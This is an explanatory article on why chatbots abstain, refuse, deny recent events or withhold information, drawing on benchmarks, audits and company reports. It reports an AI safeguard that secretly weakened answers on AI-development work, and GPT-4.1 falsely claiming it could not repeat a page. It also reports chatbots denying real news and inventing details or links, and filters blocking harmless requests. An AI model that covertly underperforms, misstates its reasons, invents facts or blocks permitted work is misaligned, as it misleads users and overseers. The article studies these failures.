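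Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has a benchmark that penalizes wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. All are hard enough that only an expert would be expected to know the answer. The models have no search tool and are told to answer only if they are confident. Fewer than 2% of the questions depend on information first made public in 2025, so recent events play almost no part.

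A second model sorts the answers into four groups. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. An answer of "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. The guess rate, which the company calls the hallucination rate, is

incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

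Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the hallucination rate is the share it answers wrongly rather than partially or not at all. Lucky guesses count as correct, so the rate excludes them. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* keeps this definition for the current version of the test, which drops questions that had become too easy.

The latest rates range from 4% to 59%. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, as of November 17. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at maximum effort, and the Google models ran at high effort, which is Argon's highest setting.

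A high guess rate does not mean that a model knows little. GPT-6.2 Astra answered more questions correctly than any other model except Claude Fable 5.2. The company's overall score for a model is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1 point. From the published scores and rates one can work out roughly what each model did with 100 questions, and how it would have scored under other penalties:

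| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Declined or partially correct | Score with no penalty | Score with penalty 1 | Score with penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 65 | 48 | about −90 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 58 | 54 | about 15 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 48 | 46 | about 30 |

Each model comes first under one of the three penalties. For someone who checks every answer anyway, Opus 5.5 is the most useful of the three, while Argon would suit a person who has no means of checking. (The comparison is a little unfair to Opus 5.5, which might have abstained more often if the instructions had mentioned a penalty of 9.)

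The rates also change quickly between releases. On the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Accuracy did not fall, so OpenAI must have changed what the model does when it does not know an answer. On the current version of the test, the rate rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

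Caution can also reduce the number of correct answers. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon's accuracy was 5 points below that of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, an earlier Google model, as one would expect if a model stops making guesses that are sometimes right. The same article reports that Argon's guess rate was 15% on the older questions and 4% on the current ones, while GPT-6 Astra's hardly changed, so figures from different versions of the questions should not be compared.

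### Whether models abstain on the right questions

A model could get a guess rate of zero simply by declining every question. Jackson and colleagues note that such a model's overall score, also zero, would have put it fourth among the 36 models they first tested. Users need a model to say "I don't know" on the questions it would otherwise get wrong.

*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Refusal Index, which measures whether a model is more likely to refuse the questions it would be more likely to get wrong if it had to answer. The index is Spearman's rank correlation between the two probabilities, so it measures how closely the ranking of questions by chance of refusal matches their ranking by chance of error. A model whose chance of refusing always rose with its chance of error would score 1, and one that refused at random would score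 about 0.

Neither probability is visible in a single reply, so Pan and colleagues estimate the correlation from two rounds of questions:

1. Ask every question and allow the model to refuse.
2. Ask the refused questions again, with instructions that require an answer.
3. Count the questions in four groups: refused or answered in the first round, and right or wrong when the model did answer.
4. Assume that a refusal occurs when a hidden score passes one threshold and an error when another hidden score passes a second threshold, and that the two scores follow a joint normal distribution. Find the correlation ρ that makes the four counts most likely.
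5. Convert it to a rank correlation with the formula (6/π) · arcsin(ρ/2).

A hypothetical model refuses 400 of 1,000 questions. When it is made to answer those 400, it gets 60 right. Of the 600 it answered at first, it got 300 right. Its error rate is 85% on the refused questions and 50% on the others, which gives an index of about 0.55. Even with this fairly good score, the model responded "I don't know" to 60 questions it could have answered correctly and gave 300 wrong answers.

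Pan and colleagues tested 16 models from 2024 and 2025 on five datasets. To find out whether caution improves a model's judgment, they gave some of the models four system prompts that made them more or less willing to refuse. Across the five models in their main comparison, the refusal rate varied between prompts by 39% of its average, and the index by only 9%. A model told to be careful got a larger share of its answers right but gave fewer correct answers in total, and on the whole it was no better at choosing which questions to refuse. The index varied more, by 23%, for one small model, Gemma-3-12B.

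Accuracy explained only about a quarter of the differences in the index between models, and the developer mattered more. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest scores, while the Gemini, GPT-4.1 and GLM models all did worse than their accuracy would predict. That ranking may well be out of date, because Google's newest models rarely guess.

The index also fell when the text given to the model did not contain the answer. Five open models averaged 0.48 on questions about facts from Wikipedia, 0.32 on sets in which half of the questions came with a passage that lacked the answer, and 0.24 with passages that contradicted each other. This is a concern for chatbots that use web search, since a failed search leaves the model with such passages.

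All the averages are well above zero, so these models' refusals carry information about what they know. The averages are also well below 1, partly because models decline some questions they could have answered, like the share prices that GPT-5 said it did not know and then picked correctly in the FinDendro benchmark. The second round can slightly overstate the number of such questions, because a model that is made to answer will sometimes be right by luck.

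### The "can't answer" signal

Anthropic has studied what happens inside a model when it declines to answer. Because conversation reveals only part of how a model works, the company's researchers developed tools that trace patterns of activity through the network and match some of them to recognizable concepts. In 2025 they applied these tools to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the two Claude models that did best on the Refusal Index.

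They found that the model declines by default. As IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* describes it, Claude starts out inclined not to answer unfamiliar questions, and "known entity" circuits can override this. A question about a person sets off roughly the following steps:

1. A signal that amounts to "can't answer" is on from the start and pushes the model toward declining.
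2. If the name is familiar, patterns that respond to known people or things become active and suppress the signal.
3. With the signal suppressed, the model writes an answer from whatever it has learned.

This mechanism can fail when a model recognizes a name but has not learned the fact in question. A chemist's name might appear in thousands of papers, none of which mention where she was born. If the name is enough to switch off the signal, the model will go on to write a birthplace, probably the wrong one. IBM's article confirms that the override sometimes happens when it should not.

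The same arrangement can also cause the opposite mistake. The model might have learned a minor poet's birthplace from a single page, but if the poet's name is too rare to count as familiar, the signal stays on and the model says it doesn't know. This could explain some of the correct answers that Pan and colleagues obtained to questions the models had refused, though they did not look inside the models.

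A newly pretrained model has no strong tendency to decline, so post-training presumably created this default or at least made it much stronger. The researchers tested their account by suppressing or adding particular patterns and watching how the output changed, according to *Seven Mental · 心智七篇*, an online summary of the research. Those tests are better evidence than a correlation would be. But the tracing method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of prompts, according to the same summary. Claude 3.5 Haiku is also a small model from 2024, and other companies' models may handle unfamiliar names differently.

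None of these steps requires the model to examine itself. The signal can produce the sentence "I don't know" the way a low fuel level turns on a warning light. However, a model may have some ability to report its own state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, researchers inserted the internal pattern for a known concept into a model's activity and observed whether its description of its own state changed. In certain scenarios, the models detected the inserted concept and named it correctly. The experiment only tested concepts that researchers had planted, so it doesn't establish that a model can check whether it knows a chemist's birthplace.

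"I don't know" is therefore a trained reply. It depends both on whether the model recognizes the subject and on how much doubt its developer has trained it to accept before declining to answer. If Gemini 4 Argon declines a question about an obscure court case and GPT-6.2 Astra answers it, the two may have learned equally little about the case, so the difference is not evidence that Google is withholding something.

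### Whether the question or the model is at fault

A chatbot asked when the mayor of Springfield took office may not answer because there are many Springfields, or because it has not learned the date.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, tested whether models can distinguish data uncertainty, where the question itself is ambiguous, from model uncertainty, where the model lacks the knowledge or skill to answer. Their benchmark, UA-Bench, has more than 3,500 questions from six datasets, some of which mainly require knowledge and others reasoning. It scores models both on their answers and on whether they attribute their uncertainty to the right source.

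None of the 18 leading models tested could reliably explain why they could not answer a question, and models that answered more questions correctly were not necessarily better at explaining this. The test is more demanding than the Refusal Index, on which a model can get full marks for refusing the right questions without explaining why.

Training can improve this ability. Ren and colleagues generated practice examples and used them to train two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good replies. Both became better at identifying the source of their uncertainty and remained as accurate as before. A developer could probably train a chatbot to ask which Springfield the user meant, or to start a search, instead of just declining.

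Both of Ren and colleagues' categories cover cases where the model would answer if it could. A refusal on policy grounds fits neither, so a model trained only on this distinction would learn two explanations for not answering, and both would be wrong when the real reason is a rule.

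## What chatbots say about events after their cutoff

A model that has not learned about a recent event can abstain or guess, as it can with any other fact it lacks. It can also describe the world as it was when its training data ended and present that as the current state of affairs. Pope Francis died on April 21, 2025, and Leo XIV succeeded him in May. If someone asks a model with data up to 2024 when Francis died, the reply will probably be one of these:

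- *Admitting the gap*: the model has no information about his death, and its data end in 2024.
- *Giving old information as current*: Francis is the head of the Catholic Church.
- *Event denial*: Francis has not died.
- *Calling the news misinformation*: Francis has not died, and the user has probably seen a hoax.
- *Inventing details*: a plausible date and cause of death, both made up.
- *Searching*: the chatbot finds news reports and answers from them.

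Real replies often mix outdated and current information. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a European Broadcasting Union study run with the BBC, 22 public broadcasters put news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in late May and early June 2025. Asked who the pope was, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis at least once. Copilot added that he had died on April 21, so its reply included the news but still gave the old answer. A chatbot that searches the web can therefore still give an outdated answer.

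Chatbots also invent details in answers about current events. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) describes a ChatGPT reply about bird flu that named two English counties where farmers supposedly had to keep poultry indoors. No such orders were in force there, and the BBC article that ChatGPT cited did not mention any.

### Why a true premise can look false

Developers want models to challenge questions that rest on a false premise, such as one about Napoleon's visit to Chicago. To do so, a model has to compare the premise with what it has learned. A real event after the cutoff and an invented event look the same in this comparison, because neither appears in the training text.

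Whether that absence means anything depends on the date. In probability theory, a piece of evidence should change the odds that something happened by the ratio

P(no trace in the training text | it happened) / P(no trace in the training text | it did not happen)

The capture of a president would fill many thousands of web pages. If its supposed date is well before the cutoff, the chance of finding no trace of a real capture in the training text is close to 0. The ratio is therefore also close to 0, and the model is right to deny the event. If the supposed date is after the cutoff, the training text contains no trace of the capture whether or not it happened, so the ratio is 1 and the odds should not change.

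A model can only apply this correctly if it knows both today's date and its own cutoff. It may not know today's date unless the system prompt supplies it, and tests by Pęzik and colleagues showed that models tend to give too early a date for their cutoff. A model that assumes the present is the end of its training data will treat any later event as one it should have learned about. Surprising events also start with low odds. A model could reasonably expect an elderly pope to die within a year or two, but not that US forces would seize a foreign head of state. Models are therefore probably most likely to deny the kind of news that most people ask about.

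A chatbot can make the same mistake after a search. Georgia's public broadcaster asked Perplexity whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and told it to use the broadcaster's website where possible. Perplexity found nothing about this there and concluded that, according to the website, Musk had not done it. The EBU toolkit classes this as an error of logic, because not covering a story is different from denying it.

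A chatbot's denial that something happened doesn't always come from its cutoff. When the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini replied that none had been and that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. Two astronauts had spent more than nine months on the International Space Station after their spacecraft malfunctioned. They went up in June 2024, a year before the test, so Gemini may well have had some of the coverage in its training data. In another reply to the same question, Gemini called the idea a misconception because no astronauts were *currently* stranded, which was true by then but didn't answer Yle's question about the past.

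### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On January 3, 2026, US forces attacked Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Within hours, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, quotes the replies Wired's executive editor, Brian Barrett, received. ChatGPT wrote "That didn't happen" and stated that the United States had not invaded Venezuela. It attributed the user's supposed confusion to sensational headlines, misinformation on social media, and a tendency to mistake sanctions or criminal charges for military action.

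News organizations had already reported the raid when Barrett asked, but Perplexity replied that no credible reporting supported the premise and that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025". It added that any sensational claims the user was seeing probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. Claude and Google's chatbot did not make the mistake.

Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior", on the grounds that a model can't know about events after its cutoff. The version of ChatGPT it used had a cutoff of September 2024, fifteen months before the raid. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University disagreed, in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026). When the Tow Center asked the same question on January 5, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model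 in two days, so the Tow Center blamed inconsistent decisions about when to search. It argued that a company that advertises up-to-date answers from the web has sold a defective product if the search does not run on a plain question about the news. It also objected that Wired's advice, to remember that chatbots may be stuck in the past, leaves users to anticipate a decision they can't see or control.

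Wired was right about the model, which could not have confirmed the capture without a search. But people use the whole product, and the Tow Center has the better argument about that. Claude and Google's chatbot handled the question on the same day that ChatGPT failed, although their models could not have learned about the raid in training either. That is better evidence for the Tow Center's argument than its retest. By January 5, far more had been written about the raid, and OpenAI had had time to step in. Marcus got correct answers from ChatGPT only a couple of hours after reading about Barrett's test, and he suspected that OpenAI's staff had patched the problem. A retest can't show whether they had or whether ChatGPT just happened to search this time.

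The cutoff explains Perplexity's answer even less well. Its reply referred to late 2025, which suggests that the system had fairly recent information, but none from that day. Perplexity spokesperson Jesse Dwyer told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Perplexity therefore used less computation on the question and may have answered from stale data.

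Either way, ChatGPT lacked the information and was not withholding it. Neither the cutoff nor the search decision explains how it worded its reply. It could have truthfully said that its information ended in September 2024, which would have let the user know to look elsewhere.

### How a chatbot decides to search

Most chatbots do not search the web for every question, because a search costs money and makes the user wait. An automated step called routing determines whether to search, based on signals from the question and its context. OpenAI says in its marketing material that ChatGPT "will choose to search the Web based on what you ask". The companies do not disclose how the choice is made, and the Columbia Journalism Review thinks the process differs between products and changes constantly.

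Routing can go wrong when the system treats its training data as sufficient and they are not. This is hard to avoid for unexpected news. If the model makes the decision, it has to detect that a question concerns something it has never encountered, from only the wording and today's date. "Who won yesterday's match?" clearly calls for a search, but a question about why the US invaded Venezuela does not if the model's training data indicate that there was no invasion.

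A test of election questions suggests that much depends on whether a chatbot searches. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports a June 2026 test in which six chatbots answered questions about voting. The study was done for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a nonprofit that studies extremism and disinformation. Search was available for every question, but some answers cited no sources, probably because the model had not searched. Only a third of these answers were complete and correct, compared with 71% of all answers in English. If the models had skipped the search only when they already knew the answer, the answers without sources should have been at least as good as the others.

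The language of the question may be one signal. When the researchers asked leading questions about election fraud, about 3% of the English replies and about 17% of the Spanish replies had no sources.

Companies can prepare for some events. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced that ChatGPT would show live vote counts from the Associated Press on election night in the United States and Brazil. OpenAI could arrange this because election dates are public long beforehand. Nobody outside the US government could have prepared this way for the raid on Caracas.

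### What models do without a search

A model answering from memory refuses more often and gets more questions wrong when they concern events after its cutoff. Almeida, Bonás and colleagues (2025) measured this in *TiEBe* with questions about notable events from 2015 to April 2025 in 22 countries and the world at large. They collected the news articles cited in Wikipedia's lists of each year's events and had the language model DeepSeek-V3 write questions and answers from them. This produced 17,370 questions in English, and translations brought the total to 23,446. DeepSeek-V3 also marked each reply as right or wrong, and it agreed with a human in 88.5% of 200 sampled cases.

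Almeida and colleagues tested nine models in April 2025, all of them now old: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and its mini version, Mistral-large, Llama 4 Maverick, two Qwen models and two from the Brazilian company Maritaca AI. Their cutoffs fell between 2023 and August 2024.

| Period of the events | Accuracy | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2017, 2018–2020 and 2021–2022 | roughly stable | unusually frequent for one model, Sabiá-3 |
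| 2023–2025 | notably lower | significantly higher for most models |

GPT-4.1, whose training data ended in July 2024, scored 14 percentage points higher than GPT-4o, whose data ended in October 2023. Its lead was only 2 points on events before 2023, so most of the difference came from nine more months of news.

Because a refusal counted as a wrong answer, the drop in accuracy includes responses that admitted the gap as well as those that made something up or denied the event. The rise in refusals shows that at least part of the drop came from models admitting they did not know. But the prompt told the models to reply in the form "Answer: your answer", which may have pushed some of them to guess.

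### What audits of news answers found

Chatbots with web search hardly ever refuse a news question. In the 2025 study by the EBU and the BBC, they refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, or about 0.5%, compared with 3% in a smaller BBC study six months earlier. Journalists judged that 20% of the answers had significant accuracy problems, and outdated information was one of the most common kinds. ChatGPT named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor after he had left office. A month after Portugal's May 2025 election, Copilot gave the 2024 result when asked who had won. The study did not give a separate rate for outdated answers.

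Chatbots had the most trouble with fast-moving stories. Excluding problems with sources, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had significant faults, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found a similar fall in refusals. According to the EBU, chatbots did not answer 31% of NewsGuard's questions in August 2024 and 0% a year later, as the products adopted web search. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) reports that the share of replies containing false claims rose from 18% to 35% over the same year. NewsGuard saw the loss of refusals as a cause of the increase. If all the remaining replies were accurate, their share also rose, from 51% to 65%, which means that right and wrong answers replaced the non-answers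 in nearly equal parts.

Several groups ran similar audits on election questions before the 2026 US midterms. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) compares ChatGPT with Google's AI search summaries in two rounds. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes Forum AI's study of four chatbots. Democracy Works' *Democracy's AI-Fueled Information Challenge* mentions a test before the Scottish election of May 2026.

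| Audit | Period | Wrong or outdated answers |
|---|---|---|
| States United, first round | September–October 2025 | 8.2% for ChatGPT, 6.9% for Google |
| States United, second round | January–February 2026 | 0% for both |
| Forum AI, in Bloomberg Government | published May 2026 | nearly 36% of answers about elections |
| Scottish test, in Democracy Works | before May 2026 | 34% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | June 2026 | 12% in English, 18% in Spanish |

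These rates differ so much mainly because the audits asked different questions and counted errors differently. States United counted only statements it could show to be false, so an answer that left out several candidates for governor could pass, and 88.9% of ChatGPT's lists of those candidates were incomplete. De la Fuente and colleagues chose ten states because their rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so their rates are probably higher than a national average would be.

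De la Fuente and colleagues also counted outdated answers separately. These made up 6% of the English answers overall and 20% of DeepSeek's. In English, 71% of replies were complete and correct and 29% were faulty, so outright refusals must have been very rare.

DeepSeek's V4 Pro model dated the current elections to 2025 in 36 replies. This may be partly because the researchers used developer interfaces to reach five of the six models. These interfaces may not give a model the current date, so it has to guess the year. People who use DeepSeek's own chatbot may therefore see fewer of these mistakes.

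Other outdated answers concerned rules that had changed long before. Minnesota changed its law in 2024 to let any adult US citizen witness an absentee ballot, but in 2026 models still often answered that the witness had to be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary. Most of the six models had presumably been trained on text from after the change. Cheng and colleagues found with Wikipedia that older text can outweigh newer text in the training data, and the old rule had been online for much longer. Official websites may have added to the problem, since they sometimes keep outdated pages and documents online, where a search can find them.

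### Replies that a reader could mistake for suppression

An outdated answer seldom arouses suspicion because it looks like an ordinary answer. Event denial seems more suspicious, especially when the user has just read the news. A chatbot that denies a US military operation and blames misinformation sounds much like a government spokesperson. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (2026), a post on the blog In That Howling Infinite, presents a long exchange with ChatGPT about Maduro's capture. "Gaslighting" implies an intention to deceive, but old data and a search that did not run are enough to produce such a denial.

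An incomplete list can also look deliberate. Arizona had at least nine declared candidates for governor in early 2026, and none of the written answers that States United collected named them all. Supporters of a missing candidate might well suspect bias, but the chatbots could easily have missed a recent entrant, because the filing period was still open and they relied heavily on Wikipedia for these answers.

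A chatbot's error can also make readers suspect a third party of withholding information. Gemini answered the Norwegian broadcaster NRK with links to NRK articles that had never existed. NRK pointed out that on polarizing topics, a reader who follows such a link may think NRK has quietly removed the article. Perplexity said that the Portuguese broadcaster RTP had no information on why people hate Tesla, although RTP had published several relevant articles.

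The language of the question can have a similar effect. In tests by Almeida and colleagues, Qwen2-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, refused more often when the questions were not in English. The researchers suggest that the cause is a lack of confidence in other languages or too little training in them, but someone who got an answer about a political event in English and a refusal in Ukrainian might attribute the difference to Chinese censorship.

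In other cases, a reader who suspected a rule would be right, or might be. Copilot declined to tell NRK about the Frosta case, in which a Norwegian doctor was accused of abusing patients, saying the topic was "off-limits". The EBU attributes such refusals to restrictions the company has set. Copilot also failed to answer a question from the Belgian broadcaster RTBF about Musk's alleged salute. It said it would check, asked for a moment, and then produced nothing more. RTBF took this for a block, but a crashed search would look the same.

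Google's behavior in early 2026 is just as hard to interpret. Around February 2, its AI search feature began answering election questions with nine words and a list of links instead of a summary of more than 200 words. Spot checks on other subjects still returned summaries, and on some days the election summaries came back. When States United asked the feature why, its answer mentioned accuracy, fewer made-up answers, and making AI search more profitable. This explanation is weak evidence, because a model has no reliable information about its company's motives. If Google did choose a different format for elections, it withheld the summaries but not the information, since the average number of links rose from 3.7 to 9.6.

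## How withholding works and what it sounds like

A company can withhold information at several points between collecting the training text and displaying a reply. The point it chooses determines whether the model has the information and what the user sees.

| Where the information stops | Does the model have it? | What the user usually sees |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, when the developer removes text | No | A wrong or muddled answer, "I don't know", or a refusal |
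| In post-training | Usually | A refusal in the model's own words, or a general answer without the details |
| In the system prompt | Usually | A refusal or a change of subject, often with no mention of the instruction |
| In a filter outside the model | Usually | An error, a canned message (a fixed text in place of the model's reply), or an answer from another model |

### Removing text before training

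Developers can leave a subject out of the training text so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* with biology that could help someone build a weapon. They trained several language models from scratch, and for the main stage of training they discarded every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the total. The filtered models did no better than chance on one set of questions about dangerous biology, and their scores in other subjects did not suffer. The models still lacked most of the dangerous knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on relevant papers, whereas knowledge that a developer has only suppressed tends to return quickly.

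A non-answer from one of these models reflects missing knowledge. But the knowledge is missing because someone decided that the model should not have it, which is also the usual reason for withholding. The filtered models answered well when the researchers gave them an abstract that contained the answer. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could therefore give its model access to a database of sensitive material only when the model is serving trusted users. The model would tell everyone else "I don't know", and this would be true of the model even though the company has the answer on file.

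A model trained on filtered data may give false answers rather than admit that it doesn't know. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When asked common health questions, filtered models wrote that bone cysts are a type of bacteria and that dry lips can be a symptom of heart disease.

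The researchers then trained the models to refuse health questions in one sentence and answer everything else. A model whose training data had lost individual medical words and phrases refused new health questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, and it kept answering general ones. A model whose data had lost whole documents refused general questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the first model had learned to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is easier than recognizing a forbidden subject. A refusal of this kind can sound like a rule even though the model lacks the knowledge it seems to be withholding.

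It is hard to tell how often removal of material from the training data explains a real non-answer. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes such removal as the preferred safeguard in specialized biology models. The training data of one such model, Evo 2, exclude the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Chatbot developers disclose less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 mentions filtering the training data but does not list any removed subjects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviors, and it warns of high costs and filtering errors. Removing every trace of one well-known politician or event would probably be even harder, so removal is an unlikely explanation when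 a chatbot fails to name one.

### Refusals and partial answers learned in training

Most withholding happens later, when the model already has the information. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains that OpenAI traditionally trained ChatGPT's models either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the user's apparent intent. The refusal was often a single line with no reason given, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". In one of the paper's examples, the older model o3 answered one request in full and refused another that asked for the same technical details, so the refusal could not have been due to missing knowledge.

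For GPT-5, OpenAI introduced safe completions, a training method that judges the reply instead of the request. The model learns to choose between a direct answer, a general answer that omits potentially harmful details, and a refusal with a brief reason and some alternatives. In reinforcement learning, each reply then earns

r = h × s

where h stands for helpfulness and s for safety, both between 0 and 1. Suppose a full answer to a dangerous question has a helpfulness of 0.9 but a safety score of 0. It earns nothing. A bare refusal might earn 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and a safe overview that points to other sources 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so training favors the overview.

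Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic. The version trained on safe completions gave safer replies to requests whose purpose could be harmless or harmful, and was more helpful within the safety rules.

Users therefore get partial answers where they used to get plain refusals. In some, the model says what it is leaving out. When GPT-5 received a technical question about igniting fireworks, it began by listing the details it would not give and said that they could enable harm. But OpenAI's policy also allows a broad overview in reply to a question about how car thieves work, and a reader might take that for everything the model knows. The reward counts a transparent refusal as helpful but, as the paper describes it, does not require a partial answer to mention what the model left out. This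 leaves room for silent omission, where a reply lacks relevant information and doesn't say so.

### Instructions and filters around the model

A system prompt can change what a model will discuss without any retraining. In tests before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic found that the model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did. The company largely dealt with this by updating the system prompt on its Claude website while it worked on a training fix for later models. The same model can therefore treat a subject differently on that website and in another company's product. The user sees only a reply in the model's ordinary voice, as with the library assistant in von Recum and colleagues' example.

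Withholding by a filter is easier to identify, if the company chooses to make it visible. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that the two are the same underlying model. Fable, the public version, has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while vetted organizations can apply for Mythos. If a filter stops Fable from answering a virology question that Mythos would answer, the cause is withholding, because both models have learned the same things.

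According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, when a filter flags a request, a less capable Claude model answers by default, a notice explains the switch, and a label shows which model wrote the reply. The filters check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and its memory of earlier conversations, so a person who asks for a summary of a folder could set off the biology filter with a document they have never opened. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that the filters on Opus 5 block attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, and no other model answers instead.

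Even with the notice, if the substitute model replies that it doesn't know, this may be true of that model but false of the one the user chose.

Filters also catch harmless requests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledged this at the June launch and reported that the safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Two months later, the company cut the number of biology blocks by about 85%, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Many of the people blocked before then had probably asked nothing dangerous.

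At its release on June 9, 2026, Fable 5 also had a safeguard that deliberately weakened its answers, without telling the user, when it detected work on cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the only disclosure was a paragraph in the 319-page system card. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect 0.03% of traffic and defended it as a way to avoid helping the developers most willing to break its terms. Researchers called it "secret sabotage". Within a day the company apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the safeguard visible. According to the system card's changelog for June 11, a switch to an Opus model replaced it.

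A user who received one of those weakened answers would have seen no refusal, and would naturally have concluded that Fable 5 was not very good at the task. Few people were affected, but once the policy was public, anyone who got a poor answer in this field had a reason to suspect that it had been weakened.

### Refusing to repeat Wikipedia

Because many replies could come from either cause, it helps to study refusals in a setting where missing knowledge is almost impossible. AI Watchman, a monitoring system that Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built to track what chatbots refuse, does this by giving the model the text it is supposed to produce. It works as follows:

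1. The researchers listed 421 social issues. They took 401 from the research topics of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, and 20 from a study of censorship on the Chinese web.
2. They collected up to ten relevant Wikipedia pages for each issue, 3,121 in all, kept the same version of each page throughout, and made a machine translation into Chinese.
3. The system sends each page to GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chatbot after the words "repeat after me". It also submits the pages to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a filter that flags text as violent, sexual or otherwise against the rules.
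4. It repeats this every two weeks for the chatbots and every week for the filter, and counts the replies that contain an error code or a typical refusal phrase.

The results below come from the summer of 2025. The last column counts pages that a system handled normally in some rounds and refused or flagged in others.

| System | Average share refused or flagged | Pages with mixed results |
|---|---|---|
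| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 62 |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 2.4% | 92 |
| DeepSeek, English | 2.5% | 7 |
| DeepSeek, Chinese | 2.7% | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 173 |

DeepSeek refused roughly 80 English pages per round. Only seven pages had mixed results, so it must have refused nearly the same ones every time. That looks like a fixed rule, and the refusals were concentrated on subjects sensitive in China. GPT-4.1 refused about 120 pages per round but had mixed results on 173, which suggests many of its refusals depended partly on chance.

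Dai and colleagues sent some pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times. It always refused "History of abortion" and never refused "Skilled worker". It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had repeated that page in the regular rounds. A single reply is therefore poor evidence of a rule. A sudden jump in a small category is also poor evidence. GPT-5's refusal rate for abortion rose from 0% to 20% in early September, while Texas was passing a law on abortion pills, but the rise came from two pages, and the researchers could not establish whether OpenAI had changed a policy.

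The models often explained their refusals, and Dai and colleagues sorted the explanations into four groups: the length of the text, content policy, unverified information and legal risk. Length was the stated reason for 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals and 5.2% of GPT-5's. On August 28, GPT-4.1 declined to repeat "Persecution of Uyghurs in China" because doing so was "not practical". The page is longer than 97% of the collection, but by early September GPT-4.1 had repeated longer articles more than 380 times. (Only about 94 pages are longer, so this figure must include the same pages in several rounds.) The request also didn't exceed any limit in OpenAI's documentation. GPT-4.1 thus claimed to be unable to do something it evidently could do. The same reply described the passage as "sensitive", which may be closer to the real cause.

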